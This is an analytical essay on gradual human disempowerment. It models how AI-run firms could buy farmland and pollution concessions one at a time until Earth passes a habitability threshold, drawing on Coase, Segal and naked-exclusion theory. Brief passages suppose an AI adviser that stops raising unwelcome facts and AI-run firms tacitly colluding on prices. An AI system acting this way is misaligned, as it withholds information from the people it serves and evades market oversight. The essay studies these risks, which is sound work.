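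The notes also include a request for specific cases in which institutions would have strong incentives to harm people, for example by producing heavy emissions or no longer growing food. Farmland concessions are an attempt at such a case. According to the notes, everyone could in principle lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but this is, at a guess, ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

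One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper listed three conditions that would make a complete loss of human power less likely. A co-author replied that the condition about AI rights mattered most and would probably start to fail first. This makes sense, because an AI-run firm that legally owns itself has no shareholders to please. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sees no competitive reason to grant AIs their own capital, because a person can let an AI make money unsupervised and still own everything it earns. The commenter was not satisfied with the co-author's answer either, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods.

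Writing from a sociologist's point of view, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and his co-authors, along with Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse, so that societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice people interpret new technology, argue about it and organise, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. In the farming district, neighbours might shun anyone who sells, or elect a government that cancels the contracts. Jedlička expects futures to branch and sometimes reverse, but not necessarily to turn out well. A violent conflict over land, for example, could destroy the property rights that made firms pay.

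Powerful people would have their own reasons to step in. Another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce roughly 40% of the world's output, and a larger share of its AI and computing. Great powers regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. Obedient AI advisers would warn those countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch replied that he still saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would give up control of their technology until it killed everyone. By 2024, he put the chance of a gradual loss of control ending in extinction at 50%. Such a large change in three years suggests that these numbers rest on very little evidence.

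A reader of Critch's 2024 post thought that most people with power would strongly oppose extinction. The harder part would be agreeing that it was coming and on which policy would prevent it, and the reader thought AI could help with both. That difficulty applies to concessions, because each sale looks harmless and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

But leaders would have to want the help. Another commenter on Kulveit and colleagues proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. If a minister would rather not hear about farmland, an obedient AI adviser may stop mentioning it.

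## What the price of one concession leaves out

An honest adviser who cared about the households above the aquifer might still tell them to sell. Their sale could turn out to be the pivotal concession that crosses the threshold, but the chance is tiny, and nearly everyone it would kill lives somewhere else. The expected damage of one concession is

*E* = *q* × *N* × *v*,

where *q* is the chance that this concession is pivotal, *N* is the number of people who would die, and *v* is the loss to each of them in money. For the world as a whole, *N* is everybody. A community that looks after its own people puts in only their number, so the price it asks leaves out the damage to everyone else.

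The formula also works without a sharp threshold. If extinction just becomes more likely as industry grows, as Growiec and Prettner assume, *q* is the amount by which this concession raises the risk.

### A million concessions

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that survival is worth $10 million to each of them, and that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000,000 concessions. A firm offers a community of 10,000 people $1 million more than their land and water are worth to them.

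The first concession has a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal. Its expected cost is $80 billion for the world but only $100,000 for the community. Each member gets $100 for bearing a risk with an expected cost of $10, so the community accepts. Everybody else on Earth bears the same risk and gets nothing.

The damage looks just as lopsided when measured in lives. A review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2022), counts a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of death for each of 310 million Americans as 310 "statistical lives" saved. By the same arithmetic, the first concession causes 8,000 deaths on average, and the community's share is 0.01 deaths.

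Assume for now that crossing the threshold kills everyone at once. As long as people are alive, they know the threshold is among the numbers of concessions they haven't yet reached, so each new concession is a little more dangerous than the last.

| Concessions already sold | Chance that the next is pivotal | Expected cost to the community | Expected cost to the world | Chance, judged from the start, that the threshold has been passed |
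|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $80 billion | 0% |
| 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | $200,000 | $160 billion | 50% |
| 900,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $800 billion | 90% |
| 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $8 trillion | 99% |

If offers stay at $1 million, sellers start to refuse only after 900,000 concessions. In nine cases out of ten, humanity never gets that far. In general, a community of *n* people who receive an offer of *B* will refuse once the number already sold exceeds

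*M* − *nv*/*B*,

where *M* is the highest possible threshold. A firm that raises its offer to $10 million can therefore keep buying until 990,000 concessions.

At $1 million each, 900,000 concessions cost the buyers $900 billion, or about $112 for every person on Earth. The world has only 800,000 communities of this size, so some must have sold more than once. Hardly anyone would take $112 for a 90% chance of death, but each seller considered only a risk of 1 in 100,000 or less, and was paid generously for it.

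The result is worse if the damage takes decades to appear. After 900,000 sales, the next seller can't infer from being alive that the threshold is still ahead. There is a 90% chance that earlier sales have already doomed the Earth, so that refusing would achieve nothing. In the remaining 10% of cases, this sale has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one that crosses the threshold. Its overall chance of doing so is therefore one in a million, the same as for the first sale. The community's expected loss from each sale stays at $100,000, and sellers accept all million offers.

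Nobody knows whether every threshold is equally likely. If scientists could show that the first 500,000 concessions were safe, selling those would be fine. But sellers would still continue to 900,000, by which point the chance of having passed the threshold would be 80%. Experiments would be needed to find out how real people behave when they are unsure of a limit.

### What $10 million means

The $10 million in the worked example is a rough number from American regulation. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average this saves one of them, and together they would pay $10 million. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, based on 26 estimates that range from $1.3 million to $30 million. Most compare wages in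 safer and more dangerous jobs, and all appeared between 1974 and 1991.

The figure is also meant for small risks. The agency's rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the agency says explicitly that the figure isn't what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. The figure still fits the example, even though extinction is certain death for everybody, because each seller faces a risk of only between one in a million and 1 in 100,000. Each seller judges their own sale correctly, and the 90% appears only when someone adds up the sales.

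Multiplying $10 million by 90% gives $9 million per person, but if people had to price the whole 90% risk of death at once, there might be no sum large enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses a standard model in which extra consumption adds less and less to a person's wellbeing, up to a ceiling. He values the remaining 40 years of a typical American's life at 180 years of average consumption. With those numbers, and ignoring interest and growth, even unlimited wealth would compensate for at most an 18% chance of death. The exact percentage depends heavily on the model, but most people plausibly have some such limit, so it would be rational for them to accept payment for each of 900,000 small risks and still refuse any sum for all of them together.

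Jones himself uses the $10 million to work out how much a country should spend to prevent extinction through AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. He finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even counting only people alive today. The worked example also leaves out future generations, so the $80 billion is too low for anyone who cares about them.

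In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones assumes losing everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. The example makes the same assumption. People might care about the survival of humanity much more than that, or less, and Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments spend on deflecting asteroids.

By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on a programme that cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, this implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones's method would suggest. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries hardly anything. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults said the country's space agency should not work on asteroid defence.

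Free riding could explain some of this, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone but pays alone. Chevalier also suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small risks, or may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Her estimate of how much the programme reduced the risk is a guess, so the $750,000 could be far off. But if sellers valued their own lives at that amount when the danger was remote and shared, they would accept $1 million offers until 992,500 concessions had been made.

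Income also affects the price. Chevalier notes that Europeans have about half the American income per head, and that estimates of the value of a life there are about half as large. If this pattern held at lower incomes, a community with a tenth of American income would ask for a tenth as much and keep selling until 990,000. It would be odd to conclude that its members' deaths matter less. The EPA uses the same figure for all Americans, regardless of income.

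Prosperity, by contrast, would make sellers less willing to accept a given price. Suppose the machine economy makes sellers ten times richer before they sign anything. Under the agency's middle estimate of how fast the value of safety rises with income, the value of a life would rise about 2.5-fold, and sellers would stop after about 750,000 concessions. Under its highest estimate, the value of a life would rise tenfold, and the first community would have no reason to accept $1 million. Greater wealth could therefore protect sellers, but firms in an economy that had grown so much could probably afford to offer ten times as much too.

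Regulators can also decide not to put a monetary value on the harm. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop doing so for the health benefits of cleaner air, because it thought the old figures suggested more certainty than was warranted. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports a lung specialist's worries about the effect on people's health. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Mondaq, 2026) argues that the law already requires the agency to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised benefits, so the change doesn't mean that no limit on pollution is worthwhile.

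The chance that a concession is pivotal is much harder to estimate than the harm from soot, so a cautious official would have an even better excuse for leaving that chance out. The official would still count the buyer's payment in dollars, and a comparison tends to favour the side that has a number when the other has none.

### Bargaining with everyone

If the problem is that most of the people at risk have no part in the deal, perhaps they should join it. According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining is costless, people should agree on the most valuable outcome no matter who held the right at the start. FindLaw's version of the theorem also includes the usual assumptions of competitive markets.

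In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) illustrates this with a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he still gives up $3 by keeping it. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than that.

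One of Coase's variations describes a small concession. A farmer spends $10 to grow $12 worth of crops on a piece of land, for a $2 profit. A cattle-raiser's herd does $3 of damage there, which he has to pay for. He would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. They agree, the field goes unplanted, and both are better off. Coase is right to count this as an improvement, because the deal harms nobody else.

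Suppose all 8 billion people could bargain over the first concession at no cost. If they had the right to stop it, the firm would have to pay each of them $10, or $80 billion in total. If the firm had the right to go ahead, they would together pay up to $80 billion to prevent it. Either way, the deal would fail if it were worth less than $80 billion to the firm and the community combined. A site that earns the firm a few million dollars falls far short of that.

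Perfect bargaining would make the buyers pay for the whole risk, but it wouldn't guarantee that humanity survives. A deal worth more than $80 billion would still go ahead, and well-informed people might accept the risk in exchange for enormous wealth.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps it. Even if each person needed just one minute to consider a proposal, humanity would spend about 15,000 person-years on every concession. Considering a million proposals would take each person nearly two years without sleep.

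AI agents could do the reading and negotiating for almost nothing, which might remove this obstacle, but a harder one would remain. Suppose the firm has the right to build and expects to make $5 million from the site. The world could pay it not to build for less than a tenth of a cent per person. But each person would prefer that others pay, as with a pledge drive for Ithaca's trains, and an AI agent that served its owner's narrow interests would recommend not contributing.

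Suppose instead that everybody has to consent. Then each person can hold out for most of the firm's profit, so the deal probably collapses and the farmland survives. That is a good result here, but the same rule would also stop people from building a harmless bakery.

A firm with the right to build could also threaten to build plants it doesn't want, just to be paid not to. Coase considers a cattle-raiser who enlarges his herd for this reason, but dismisses it as manoeuvring that happens before an agreement and doesn't change the long-run outcome. That is more plausible for two neighbours than for an industry that can quickly draw up plans for a huge number of factories.

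Coase also saw that smoke that affects a vast number of people is a different problem from straying cattle. He thought government regulation could do better than the market in such cases, but he also thought economists tended to overestimate the advantages of regulation, and that doing nothing is sometimes cheaper.

Letting a larger group decide is a partial remedy that doesn't require billions of people to strike a bargain. A national government that counted the risk to all 340 million of its citizens would want at least $3.4 billion for the first concession, and a country of a million people would want $10 million. Either would turn down the $1 million that satisfies a community of 10,000. But even the larger country's price would leave out more than 95% of the damage, so a rich enough buyer could pay it. The asteroid figures also suggest that governments may not fully count the risk to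 their own people.

### Who holds the right

Under the Coase theorem, who holds the rights at the start affects who ends up richer but not what gets built. Coase qualifies this with "questions of equity apart". The theorem holds only if people would pay about as much to prevent a loss as they would demand to allow it, and often they wouldn't.

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes the usual experiment. A researcher gives one person a coffee mug and asks how much they would accept to return it (their willingness to accept). The researcher asks another person, who has no mug, how much they would pay for one (their willingness to pay). The first amount is usually much larger than the second, and the gap is wider than most economists expected.

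A water supply or a habitable planet is not as easy to replace as a mug. *Loss of Substitutability*, a theoretical note, finds that when nothing else is a perfect substitute for what people lose, standard economic theory can imply that no finite compensation is enough. By contrast, a model of loss aversion, in which people dislike losses more than they like gains, implies that a finite amount would be enough.

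Poverty widens the gap further. Suppose a family has $200 in savings and depends on a well that a factory would poison. The factory is worth $20,000 to its owner. If the owner has the right to pollute, the family can offer only $200, or a little more if it can borrow, and the owner builds. If the family has the right to clean water, it may turn down $20,000 or any other sum, in which case the owner doesn't build. Bargaining costs nothing in either case and the family is equally attached to its well, so the outcomes differ only because of who has to pay whom.

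The $10 million figure used for the million concessions measures what people would pay for safety, but the communities are selling it. If they demand five times as much to take on a risk as they would pay to remove it, they will stop after 500,000 concessions, and the chance that the threshold has been passed falls from 90% to 50%. A buyer who offers $5 million instead of $1 million can raise the chance back to 90%.

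Owning a field doesn't protect a household from the risk added when another community sells. The household has no right to refuse that risk and no realistic way to pay the community not to sell. It may be well paid for one or two sales of its own, but it receives no compensation for the risk from hundreds of thousands of others.

### Whether rising prices would stop the sales

An economist might say that this ignores scarcity, because rising food prices would discourage further sales of farmland. Speculators who expected a famine might buy farms early and push prices up sooner. At some point the land would be worth more for growing wheat than for a solar plant, and the sales would stop well before people starved.

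Coase briefly notes the first part of this when he writes that if cattle-raising commonly destroyed crops, the price of those crops might rise and farmers would plant more. He then sets it aside to concentrate on a single farmer, and a household that considers only its own sale makes the same simplification. The household above the aquifer may be right that its own harvest doesn't affect the price of bread, but a thousand such sales would affect it.

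For farmland, the objection is largely correct. Land has owners, who can sell to the highest bidder and hold out for more as land gets scarce. But a higher price doesn't get food to the people who need it most. Crops take up about a fifth of a hectare per person. If farmland rents for $300 a hectare per year and rents rise 700-fold, as in the earlier calculation from Barnett's formula, the land needed to feed one person would cost $42,000 a year. If a household of four had sold its farm for $750,000 and kept the proceeds in cash, the money would run out in less than five years. If it had bought shares in the firms instead, it could probably still afford food.

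Prices that high would also encourage people to grow food in towers or make it from microbes, which would save many lives if those methods used little land and energy. Some people would be rich enough to keep buying ordinary bread. So a shortage of farmland could cause a famine among the poor, but it's hard to see how it could kill everyone as long as some human owners can outbid the machines.

The objection fails for damage that everyone shares. Nobody owns the climate, so nobody can charge more for it as it gets closer to failing. Food prices will rise after bad harvests, but the extra money will go to farmers who still have food to sell, not to anyone who could refuse to let a firm release more heat. Speculation doesn't help either, because traders who correctly predict that everyone will die won't be alive to profit from it.

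Courts have long had trouble giving people rights over air. Coase describes an English pub, the Jolly Anglers, whose cellar drew its air through a shaft into a neighbour's well. When the neighbour blocked the well, the court made him reopen it, because the air followed a definite channel and the pub had used it for over forty years. In an earlier case, a man's chimneys began to smoke after his neighbours built a high wall and stacked timber on their roof. He lost because he was claiming a share in "the general current of air common to all mankind".

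A household can refuse to sell its well, but it has no right to stop others from heating the air above it. Unless a government sets a price on added heat, a firm that warms the atmosphere when harvests are about to fail pays nothing for doing so, just as the first firm did.

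## How a buyer can win every consent in turn

Each household treats its neighbours' sales as outside its control, but a firm that wants a whole region can choose the order in which it buys, and each sale may make life worse for the people who haven't sold yet. Once half the farms above the aquifer have been sold, the school and the vet may have closed, and the firm's pumps may have lowered the water in the remaining wells. Staying is then worth less to the households that are left, so the firm can offer them less to sell.

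Economists call this contracting with externalities. One party makes separate deals with many others, and each deal changes the others' *outside options*, which are what they would get by refusing.

### Three valleys

Suppose three valleys share a river. Each is worth 10 to its people if none of the three has sold to industry, 6 if one of the others has sold, and 2 if both have. A firm gains 7 from each valley it buys. It visits the valleys in a fixed order and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone can see which valleys have already sold, and people who sell move away, so later sales don't affect them. If an offer equals what a valley's people would get by refusing, assume they sell.

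The valleys are worth 30 to their people and only 21 to the firm, so selling all three destroys value. The firm can still buy them all for 14. We can see how by starting with the last decision and working backwards, a method game theorists call backward induction.

If both other valleys have sold when the firm reaches the third, refusing is worth 2 to the third valley, so the firm offers 2. If only one has sold, refusing is worth 6, so the firm offers 6 and still gains 1. If neither has sold, refusing is worth 10, which is more than the firm will pay.

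Once the first valley has sold, the people of the second can keep 6 only if the third valley also refuses to sell. But if they refuse, the firm will buy the third valley for 6 and leave them alone with 2. So they accept 2 from the firm.

If the first valley refuses to sell, the second will want 10 and the third will then want 6. The firm would have to pay 16 for land that earns it 14, so it would give up and each valley would keep 10. The first valley therefore won't sell for less than 10. The firm loses 3 on that purchase and makes 5 on each of the other two, for a total profit of 7.

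Each valley receives at least its outside option on the day it signs, so premise 2 holds exactly as stated. But together the valleys get 14 instead of 30, because the firm compensates the last two only for what the earlier sales have left them.

The second and third valleys lose 8 each, so they would pay the first to refuse. The firm could offer the first valley up to 17 before making a loss, but the valley would still do better to refuse if its neighbours paid it a little over 7. Three valleys might manage such a deal, but a thousand districts would probably fail because each could leave the others to pay.

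The prices also depend on how much the firm gains, in a way that is bad news for the valleys.

| Firm's gain from each valley | Prices paid to the first, second and third | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 | No sales | 0 |
| Between 6 and 8 | 10, 2, 2 | 14 |
| More than 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

With a gain of 9, the firm would still pay 16 for the second and third valleys if the first refused. The first valley would then be left alone with 2, so it sells for 2. In the previous section, a richer buyer won consent by offering more. Here a buyer with more to gain can pay less, because people believe its threat to buy from the others if one refuses.

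### Sellers who can't move away

The assumption that sellers escape later damage is reasonable for a lost school or a dry well, which a family that has moved to town no longer needs, but it is wrong for heat or famine. Suppose the second and third sales will harm the first valley's people by *h* even after they leave. They will want 10 + *h*, and the firm's profit will fall to 7 − *h*. If *h* is more than 7, the firm never starts.

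In the habitability case, *h* might include everyone's death. If the first valley's people knew this and could stop the sales, they would refuse any sum. But if refusing would not stop the sales, damage that falls on both sellers and holdouts does not affect the price that sellers will accept. Suppose the third sale will cost the second valley's people 1 wherever they live. Refusing leaves them with 2 − 1, and selling at a price *p* leaves them with *p* − 1, so they still sell for 2.

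With three valleys, then, the first seller may protect everyone. With thousands of districts, hardly anybody is in that position.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, proves two results about such large numbers of sellers. The first is that one seller's influence vanishes as the number of sellers grows, if each contract has only a small effect on the total and people's payoffs change smoothly with the total. Payoffs don't change smoothly at a lethal threshold, because a single sale can in principle push the total past it. The second result is that influence vanishes even there if each seller has a small chance of failing to reply, say because a letter gets lost, and there are enough sellers for many replies to go missing, since no seller can then count on being the one who decides the outcome.

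### When separate bargains go wrong

Most of Segal's paper is about a more general question, which is when a buyer who deals with everyone separately will buy the right amount. In the basic model the buyer makes all the offers publicly and at once, and each seller gets exactly its outside option. The buyer keeps the rest, so

buyer's profit = total gain to all the parties − sum of the sellers' outside options.

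A buyer can therefore earn more by creating value or by making refusal less attractive. If other people's sales don't affect someone who refuses, the buyer can earn more only by creating value, so it chooses whatever is best for the parties as a whole. It tends to buy too much if sales hurt refusers and too little if sales help them.

The valleys are an example of the case where sales hurt those who refuse. With no sales, the total is 30, and the valleys would get all 30 by refusing, which leaves the firm nothing. If all three sell, the total falls to 21, but a valley that refused while the other two sold would get only 2. The firm can therefore pay each valley 2 and keep 21 − 6 = 15, so it prefers this outcome even though the total is lower.

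The result about buying too much or too little holds only if the total gain depends just on the total amount people sell, and sales come in equal units. Segal gives an example with two sellers in which it fails because one seller's trade affects how much the buyer wants from the other. The result also shows only whether the buyer is pushed towards buying too much or too little, so a particular buyer might still buy the right amount.

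Segal also gives examples closer to ordinary life. A corporate raider who plans to loot a company can buy its shares cheaply, because any shareholder who refuses to sell will own part of a looted company. Voters may sell their votes to someone who then carries out a policy that harms them all. Under "yellow dog" contracts, workers each promise not to join a union that would have increased their joint bargaining power.

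"Best for the parties as a whole" leaves out everyone else, and Segal says in a footnote that efficiency in this sense has no moral appeal when a deal affects outsiders. So even in the reassuring case, where refusers aren't harmed by their neighbours' sales, the deals can still harm a distant country that gets the heat. Outsiders can sometimes push back. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose production provokes boycotts, which discourage it from polluting. Boycotts would have less effect on AI-run firms that sell mostly to one another.

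The buyer might also promise the first valley to leave the other two alone. Segal shows why such a private promise is hard to believe. In his example, a supplier sells to two shops, and the retail price falls as they stock more. Suppose the three together earn the most when each shop buys a quarter of a unit and sells it at a price of 1/2. Once the first shop has bought its share, the supplier and the second shop can earn more between them by raising the second shop's share to 3/8 of a unit. The retail price then drops to 3/8, and the first shop loses a quarter of its revenue.

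People who see this coming will pay less or, in the valleys' case, demand more. Segal finds that a buyer never does better with private offers than with public ones it can commit to. This would give an AI-run firm known for keeping its word an advantage over a secretive one, so honest firms may not be safer.

### If the sellers coordinate

In Segal's basic model, the firm can offer each valley 2, and all of them accept because each expects the others to. If each expected the others to refuse, they would all refuse and keep 10. A possible objection is that the valleys only need to talk to each other and agree to refuse.

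In *Contracts and Externalities*, a 2003 working paper with a 2006 journal version, Genicot and Ray remove this way out. They assume that outside options are better when more people are still free of contracts, as in the valleys, and explicitly rule out coordination failures. If the buyer can't return to anyone who refuses, the only possible outcome has two phases. The buyer first makes simultaneous offers to a number of people, on good but varying terms. It then approaches the rest one at a time, with offers that drop abruptly to nearly the lowest of all the outside options.

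The valleys show the same pattern on a small scale, with one good price followed by two poor ones. This pattern may make the process look better than it is, because the first deals people hear about are the generous ones, and the early sellers have already gone by the time offers fall.

Genicot and Ray also consider a buyer who can keep making offers. Many outcomes are then possible, and in some the sellers hold out for a while, but they always give in after a finite time. The longest possible delay grows without limit as sellers put more weight on the future from one offer to the next. Even so, their overall payoff stays below what they would have had by remaining free, and the gap does not shrink to zero.

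Sellers can refuse a huge number of offers and still end up much worse off than they would be if free, because the number of refusals can grow without the delay lasting any longer. Suppose people discount the future by 5% a year, hold out for thirteen and a half years at 10 a year, and then get 2 a year for ever. That is worth about as much to them as a steady 6 a year. The delay contains about 14 refusals if the firm calls once a year and nearly 5,000 if it calls every day.

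Even so, years of delay could matter more to humanity than they do to the sellers in the model. The delay would give scientists time to look for the threshold and firms time to learn to build in space. But an industry that doubles every year could do much of its damage elsewhere while one region held out.

### Signing because everyone else will

Antitrust economists have studied a similar problem in exclusive dealing, where customers promise to buy from only one seller. The traditional view was that a monopolist couldn't profit from using such contracts to keep out a rival, because compensating each customer for the loss of cheaper goods would cost it more than it gained.

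Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley agree in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that this is right when one unsigned customer is enough to bring in the rival. But suppose there are 100 customers and the rival needs at least 15 to cover its costs. The monopolist then needs only 86 signatures to keep the rival out. A customer who expects 86 others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and may do it without being paid. If all the customers expected the others to refuse, they would refuse too, and everyone would get lower prices.

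They also work through a case where the monopolist asks customers in turn. It needs 90 signatures out of 100. Keeping the rival out earns it an extra 10 from each customer and costs each customer 14. Paying 90 people in full would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. Suppose instead that it pays 70 people 14 each, which costs 980. Once that money is spent, the monopolist would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures, because they would earn it another 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 can see that it will succeed whether or not any one of them resists, so they sign for nothing. If the first 70 can see this from the start, the monopolist needn't pay them either.

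Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this step-by-step reasoning in 2000. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley thanked them for the improvement in a reply, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), and repeated that exclusion by contract is normally too expensive and works only under limited conditions.

Farming districts plausibly meet one of these conditions. A few scattered farms may not be able to support a grain store or maintain the irrigation channels, much as 14 customers can't support a rival seller, so a family that wants to stay needs enough neighbours to stay too. The buyer therefore needs only enough families to consent that staying becomes pointless for the rest.

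Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely if customers could easily talk to one another. A buyer of consents could respond with offers that expire before people have time to talk. In *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment based on these models, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that communication made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make every customer the same offer. When the seller could offer different terms to different customers, communication led it to divide and conquer, winning some over with good terms so that the rest had little reason to resist. Allowing the seller to vary its terms made exclusion more likely among customers who could communicate.

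So talking helps much more if the firm has to offer every valley the same price. It would have to pay 10 to start the sequence, and paying all three valleys 10 would total 30, more than the 21 it gains.

Another experiment, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), compared asking buyers one at a time with asking them all at once. Asking in turn kept the rival out more often, as theory predicts, but it cost the seller a lot, which theory doesn't predict. The payments of 2 in the valley example are probably too low for real people, who may refuse a miserable offer even when refusing is pointless. A firm that gains 7 per valley could pay each of the last two 5 and still make a profit.

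### Whom to approach first

A cautious firm might not want to rely on people predicting what their neighbours will do. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies offers made at the same time but ordered so that each person can reason from the previous person's acceptance. The first offer is worth accepting whatever the others do. The second is worth accepting for anyone who realises that the first person will accept, and so on.

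For the valleys, these offers are 10, 6 and 2, a total of 18, compared with 14 when the firm visits the valleys in turn. The second valley gets 6 because the firm can no longer wait for it to refuse and then buy the third. The firm still makes 3, and it needn't worry that all the valleys will refuse together.

If the valleys are identical, the order doesn't matter. Chan's main result covers valleys that differ. Suppose one valley is poor and has half as much at stake as the others, so refusing is worth 5, 3 or 1 to it in first, second or third place, rather than 10, 6 or 2. Putting it first costs the firm 5 + 6 + 2 = 13, while putting it last costs 10 + 6 + 1 = 17. Because the first place is the most expensive, the firm gives it to the people with the least to lose. Chan proves that this kind of ranking is the buyer's best choice for a wide range of beliefs about how people will behave, provided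 the buyer is fairly pessimistic and people's effects on one another have a certain mathematical structure.

In Chan's model of networks, the order in which the buyer approaches people depends on how much each person cares about the others' choices, relative to how much their own choice matters to others. The number of connections a person has makes no difference, because a well-connected person affects many others but is also affected by many, and the two effects cancel out. For something everyone shares, such as a public good, the order depends only on how much each person values it, and the buyer starts with whoever values it least.

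This suggests that a firm buying pollution rights would start where people would accept the least money for the harm, often in the poorest places. Compared with their alternatives, the poor would get the best deals, though perhaps not the most money.

A buyer can sometimes save more by hiding the order in which sellers sign, even though hiding the offers themselves hurts the buyer in Segal's model. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes the same principle in a team of workers whose efforts reinforce one another. The first worker needs a reward large enough to justify working alone, and each later one needs less because the earlier ones are already working. The survey reports a finding by Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport that an employer can cut costs by keeping workers unsure of their place in the order. Similarly, a district that doesn't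 know how many others have signed can't be sure it is the one that should get 10.

### The last owner on the route

People who assemble land for railways or dams often have the opposite problem, in which the last owner to sell demands a very high price. Economists call this the holdout problem. If it always occurred, buying up the Earth one parcel at a time would get steadily more expensive and probably stop.

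Suppose the firm wants to build a reservoir that floods all three valleys. It gains 21 if it buys all three and nothing if it misses one. The second valley now has a real veto, because the firm has no reason to buy the third without it. If the second valley refuses after the first sale, it is left with 6 instead of 2, so the prices become 10, 6 and 2. The firm still makes 3, because it alone sets the prices.

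Now suppose the valleys can bargain, and each sale splits the remaining gain equally. By the time the firm reaches the third valley, it can't recover what it paid the first two. The reservoir is worth 21 to the firm, and the third valley would accept as little as 2, so they settle halfway, at 11.5. That leaves the firm 9.5 before subtracting the earlier payments. Knowing this, the firm would pay the second valley 7.75, halfway between that valley's minimum of 6 and the 9.5, which leaves 1.75. The first valley won't accept less than 10, so the firm never starts.

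The holdout problem therefore depends mostly on whether the buyer can do without any particular parcel and whether sellers can make demands. Rasmusen and colleagues note that in their model, without take-it-or-leave-it offers, customers whose signatures were crucial could demand all the monopolist's later profits.

Solar panels can go on almost any sunny field, and permits to release heat are interchangeable. A firm buying either can usually find another seller if one refuses, like the buyer in the original valley example. A canal or a single large plant needs particular pieces of land, which gives the last owners to sell a strong bargaining position. A firm planning a canal can weaken that position by preparing several routes and paying owners for options to buy, so that it loses little if one route fails. For railways and roads, governments often overcome owners' refusals with compulsory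 purchase. If they did the same for AI-run industry, the households above the aquifer would lose the right to refuse.

People also gain by holding out when others' sales make refusal *more* valuable. In Segal's examples, shareholders who expect a new owner to improve their company would each rather keep their shares and benefit from the improvement, and when someone buys up factories to create a monopoly, the owners who don't sell benefit from higher prices.

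A farmer who refuses to sell may eventually gain from other farmers' sales, because food prices rise as farms disappear. But the first few sales in a district barely change the world price of wheat and may ruin the local wells, so early on a farmer who refuses mostly loses. Much later, when a large share of the world's farmland has gone, a farmer who still has good soil and water may do very well.

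But the holdouts wouldn't necessarily keep the total below the habitability threshold. If 90% of the concessions on offer were enough to cross it, the Earth would become uninhabitable however high a price the owners of the last 10% demanded.

Holding out may also fail when people can keep renegotiating. *Multilateral contracting with externalities* (Gomes) models parties who write and rewrite contracts over time, and they agree without delay if an agreement among all of them is efficient. If a reservoir is worth 40 to the firm, the firm could pay the owners of each valley more than 10, so in a model like this the owners should eventually agree, however stubborn they are at first. They would have no reason to consider anyone downstream who wasn't part of the negotiation.

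### More than one buyer

Suppose two rival firms bid for each valley, and each would gain 7 from any valley it won. Once the first valley had sold, competition would push the prices of the others up to 7, leaving the firms no profit. So neither firm has a reason to pay the first valley 10 for land worth 7, since only a buyer without rivals could recover that loss from the later sellers. The first valley therefore keeps its land, and so do the others.

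If the land were worth 12 to each firm, competition would push the price of every valley up to 12, and all three valleys would sell and be better off. This is much fairer than the result in the table, where a single buyer with a gain above 8 pays each valley 2, but it does nothing for outsiders.

Competition helps less if one valley would sell anyway. Suppose the first is the poor valley, where refusing is worth only 5 when nobody else has sold, so it accepts 7. The second valley can now get at most 6 by refusing, so it also accepts 7, and then so does the third. Together they receive 21, but they would have had 25 if nobody had sold. The first valley gains 2, and the other two lose 3 each. Neither firm planned this or paid extra to start it, so it is closer to Kahn's small decisions than to divide and conquer.

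Promises are also less useful when there are several buyers. A single firm could make a binding public promise to buy no more than one valley, which would let the first seller ask for less compensation. But when there are many firms, none can promise that the others will stop.

It is hard to say whether AI-run firms would bid against one another. Firms that run on copies of the same AI system might learn to avoid bidding up the prices they pay, without making any agreement that a court could find. The valleys would then, in effect, face a single buyer again.

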